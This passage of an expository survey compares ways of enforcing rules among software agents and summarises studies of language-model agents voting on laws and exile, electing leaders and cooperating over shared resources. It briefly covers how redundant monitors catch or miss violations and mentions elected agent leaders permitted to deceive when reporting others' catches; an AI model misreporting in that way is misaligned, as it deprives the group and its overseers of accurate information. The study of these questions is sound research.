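| Social law | Every maker programs its agent to bid only within its budget | Nothing during the auction | Agreeing on the law in advance | Low, since any change requires new programs |
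| Regimentation | The software rejects bids above the buyer's deposit | Every bid and every deposit | Money tied up in deposits | Low, since it also stops an honest buyer who is briefly short of cash |
| Enforcement | The market fines or bans buyers that do not pay | Payments and the buyers' identities | Checks, and boxes that stay unpaid | High, since the market can excuse a bank failure |
| Electronic institution | Governors check each message and keep buyers from leaving before they pay | Every message | Computing, and specifying each step in advance | Low |
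| Contract | Boat and buyer agree on a penalty for late payment | Whether this buyer paid on time | Negotiation and disputes | High, but only for the two parties |

Suppose the market sells 1,000 boxes a day and fines keep the share of unpaid boxes at 1%. If each unpaid box causes a loss of €50 that nobody recovers, the daily loss is €500. Deposits would prevent this loss, but if they tie up money at a cost to buyers of €1 per box, or €1,000 a day, fines are better. If the fish spoils and each unpaid box causes a loss of €200, the daily loss is €2,000 and deposits are better. The engineer's reply to Castelfranchi is therefore strongest where a single violation does great harm and prevention is cheap.

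None of the methods in the table deals with the rule against secret agreements. Buyers can make these agreements outside the auction, where no governor reads their messages. The market could look for suspicious patterns, such as buyers who win in strict rotation, and investigate them. Because this evidence is indirect, the market will sometimes accuse innocent buyers.

### Many imperfect monitors

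Grossi and colleagues mention three ways to detect violations: random checks, constant monitoring and reports from other agents, which the institution must verify. All of them can fail. An operator can use several monitors to share the work or to reduce errors. If five monitors each watch a fifth of the bids, each has less to do, but together they detect no more violations than one monitor that watches everything. If all five watch every bid, they do five times the work, and the benefit depends on how many of them must agree before the market acts.

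Suppose each monitor notices 30% of violations and wrongly objects to 2% of innocent bids, and the monitors make their errors independently. The last two columns of the table are for 1,000 bids, of which 20 break a rule.

| When the market acts | Share of violations detected | Share of innocent bids accused | Violations detected | Innocent bids accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor objects | 30% | 2% | 6 | 20 |
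| At least one of five objects | 83% | 9.6% | 17 | 94 |
| At least two of five object | 47% | 0.4% | 9 | 4 |
| At least three of five object | 16% | less than 0.01% | 3 | 0 |

Acting on any single objection catches most violations, but it also flags more than five innocent bids for each guilty one. Requiring two objections catches more violations than a single monitor does, with fewer false accusations for each correct one. This advantage depends on the monitors making errors independently. If all five run on the same language model, they may miss the same violations and make the same false accusations, which would make five monitors hardly better than one.

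Distributing the monitors also limits what each can see. A governor that reads only one buyer's messages cannot tell that three buyers are taking turns, because each bid looks normal on its own. To detect the pattern, somebody has to combine the records. The monitors could exchange them directly, but then each has to trust what the others send. If the monitors belong to different owners, each also has a reason to leave the work to the others, like the second-order free riders in the database example.

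### Agents that write their own laws

In all these systems, either a designer or two contracting parties set the rules. Language-model agents can also write rules for their whole group. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents shared a simulated lake for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and any agent that could not cover a shortfall from its savings starved and left the game. The remaining fish doubled after each round, up to the lake's capacity.

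The agents discussed possible laws and wrote them as short Python programs. A checker tested each proposal on a copy of the game and gave the voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approved, the software carried out the law in every later round. Laws could limit catches, impose penalties, move savings between agents or exile a member.

Rehm used three lakes. The first always held up to 100 units, so the agents could catch 50 per round indefinitely and needed only 35. The capacity of the second fell to 65, which left just enough for everyone if the agents saved fish early on. The capacity of the third fell to 56, so it could then sustain a catch of only 28 per round, enough for four agents but not five.

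The table shows how often a group lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving. Exile does not count as starvation. Each figure comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models.

| Version | Capacity stays at 100 | Capacity falls to 65 | Capacity falls to 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion but no laws | 52.5% | 5% | 0% |
| Laws by majority vote | 75% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Majority vote, with extended reasoning | – | – | 27.5% |
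| Majority vote, with 100 units in a common fund | – | – | 27.5% |
| One agent can pass laws alone | – | – | 15% |

Laws seemed to help on the first lake, but the difference of nine runs is no longer statistically significant once Rehm corrects for the number of comparisons. On the other two lakes, laws made hardly any difference.

The agents proposed laws that would have left fewer of them to feed, but they rarely passed them. Across the three lakes, 17% of the proposals in the standard version would have exiled a member whom the summary named, and only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposals to limit catches. Many of the exile proposals were also harsher than necessary. On the third lake, exiling one agent early enough would have left four, whom the lake could feed. Yet 91 of the 118 proposals there that named whom to exile would have exiled two or more agents, often including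 the one that wrote the proposal, and only one of the 91 passed.

The common fund could in principle cover the shortfall without an exile. Five agents fall 7 units short per round on the shrunken lake, so the fund's 100 units would last 14 rounds, longer than the whole game. The agents still had to pass laws to distribute the fund, and 29 of the 40 groups failed. Of the 11 that succeeded, 10 kept all five members. With extended reasoning, by contrast, all 11 successful groups reduced their membership.

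Giving one agent the power to pass laws alone did not solve the problem either. The improvement over majority voting was not statistically significant. Every exile law the ruler considered took effect, but groups with a ruler passed slightly fewer laws in total than groups that voted. Rehm points out that the result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of concentrated power.

The voting procedure strongly influenced whether voters approved a law. Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed when its exile would happen. When the exile was immediate, so that the summary named the victim, 8% of voters approved. When it would happen in a later round, so that the summary named nobody, 55% did. Two thirds of the voters who saw the usual one-sentence description of the delayed version mentioned the exile in their reasons, so the higher approval was not simply a result of voters overlooking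 it.

Adding one sentence to the instructions could have an even larger effect. In a separate test, agents facing severe scarcity accepted their own exile 34% of the time. This rose to 91% when the instructions included a sentence about duty to the community, and fell to 2.5% when they included one about acting in their own interest. A group of agents without a ruler can therefore still depend heavily on whoever writes the instructions and designs the ballot.

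### Elected leaders

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) had groups of 8 or 20 agents share a resource for up to six cycles and elect a leader. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents voted. Every agent then decided privately how much to take, so the leader could not compel anyone. But only the leader saw how much each agent had taken, and it reported this to the group, truthfully or not.

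The table shows results for groups of eight GPT-4o agents instructed to be honest. The total catch is the amount the whole group took during a run.

| Leadership | Total catch | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Runs that survived all cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 118 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Elected leader | 179 | 4.5 | 63% |
| Permanent leader, average of four types | 167 | 3.8 | 53% |
| Permanent leader who favours the group | 221 | 5.8 | 90% |
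| Permanent leader who competes with the group | 101 | 1.1 | 0% |

Across three models and 640 runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55% more than groups without leaders and survived more than twice as long. In groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents, the resource always collapsed in the first cycle when there was no leader, but lasted 5.6 cycles on average when there was an elected one.

In the GPT-4o groups, a good permanent leader did even better than elected leaders, but elections help a group avoid a bad leader when it doesn't know the candidates' character. Voters mostly chose well, and competitive candidates often received no votes. But the result depended on who ran. When the instructions permitted deception and most of the candidates were selfish, GPT-4o groups survived only 1.8 cycles, no longer than groups without a leader.

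Some of the improvement may come from the candidates' personalities rather than from leadership. Faulkner and colleagues gave the four candidates personalities, while groups without leaders consisted only of neutral agents. With GPT-4o and honest instructions, candidates who favoured the group took 3 to 5 units per cycle, less than the 6.25 that each agent could take sustainably on average. This left more for everyone, whether or not those candidates won. A fairer comparison would put the same eight personalities into a group without elections.

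### Large groups without leaders or laws

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed nearly all means of control. Their agents could not communicate, punish each other or recognise anyone, and each learned only how many members of its group had cooperated in the previous round. This resembles many personal assistants using the same online service, which slows down for all of them if too many send frequent requests.

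Willis and colleagues had three small commercial models write strategies, half selfish and half collective, and turn them into code. The resulting 9,216 programs could play thousands of games without further calls to a model. They then simulated 512 users, who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. The table shows how well the groups did after 2,000 generations, where 0% is the worst possible total payoff and 100% the best.

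| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk, where enough members must contribute to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource that grows back | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, 81% to 91% of users ended up with selfish strategies. Group size matters because contributions in this public goods game are doubled and split equally, so a contributor gets back half of each unit in a group of 4 but only about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups also vary more by chance, so a few will consist almost entirely of cooperators, whose high payoffs lead other users to copy them.

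Collective strategies did not always work well together. When Willis and colleagues put 64 of them, all by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, in the shared-resource game, the group achieved only about half of the possible payoff. The other two models' collective strategies did well at that size. The exact outcome of the imitation also depended on how strongly users responded to differences in payoff, but larger groups were consistently riskier.

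Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, also studied collective risk, but their agents decided again each round and could see what every player had contributed. Six players started with 40 units each and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total fell short of 120, a catastrophe destroyed all their savings with a known probability. Players who split the target equally contribute 20 units each and keep 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps an average of 40 units when the risk is 0%, 20 when it is 50% and 4 when it is 90%. A group should therefore meet the target only if the risk is above 50%.

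Four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when there was no risk. Their cooperation mostly did not depend on the level of risk. Human groups in an earlier experiment did respond to it, reaching the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%.

A shared habit can keep order among similar agents but fail when a different kind of agent joins. Groups made up only of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target. Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. If all six agents contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds, the total is 108. Five agents then raise it to 118 in the last round, so one missing contribution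 of 2 units is enough to miss the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents tended to contribute slightly more than their share, so groups of them could make up for a missing contribution.

Huynh and colleagues also calculated which models would spread if agents copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six agents, imitation favoured Qwen3-235B, because the player that contributes least always ends up with more than the others in the same game. At a risk of 90%, the resulting groups would reach the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if each model were equally likely. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was 50% or 90%. So a large population is not necessarily worse. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, the groups themselves grew, so each agent's contribution made less difference to its own payoff.

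### Three meanings of "without central control"

People who describe a system as having no central control can mean different things:

- **No ruler.** No agent or official can direct or punish the others while the system runs.
- **No common infrastructure.** The agents do not depend on a shared program to check, record or carry out what they do.
- **No designer.** Nobody chose the rules for the whole group in advance.

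| System | No ruler | No common infrastructure | No designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic laws for robots | Yes | Yes | No |
| Electronic institution | No, governors can block any message | No | No |
| Contracts between agents | Yes, unless a court or platform enforces them | Only if the parties can enforce them alone | Partly, since the parties choose the terms |
| Laws by majority vote (Rehm) | Yes | No, software tests the laws and carries them out | Partly, since agents write the laws but not the voting rules |
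| Elected leaders (Faulkner and colleagues) | Partly, since leaders can persuade but not compel | No, software runs the elections and informs the leader | No |
| Anonymous strategies (Willis and colleagues) | Yes | Nearly, since agents share only a count of cooperators | Partly, since researchers chose the game but no rules of conduct |
| Collective risk (Huynh and colleagues) | Yes | No, software collects contributions and shows them to all | Partly, since researchers set the target but not the shares |

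None of these systems fully meets all three conditions. The robots need neither a ruler nor shared software, but only because a designer wrote good laws and every programmer follows them. Rehm's agents have no ruler, but they need software to carry out an exile. Willis and colleagues' agents come closest, and they did very badly in large groups. This comparison cannot show that the lack of control caused the bad results, because the experiments also differ in their games, models and group sizes.

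Training may act as a weak form of common design for agents that nobody designed to work together, because it can give their models common habits, probably including that of contributing an equal share. But such habits don't guarantee restraint. Willis and colleagues mention that programs downloading training data for language models from small code-hosting websites competed so aggressively that some of the sites went offline.
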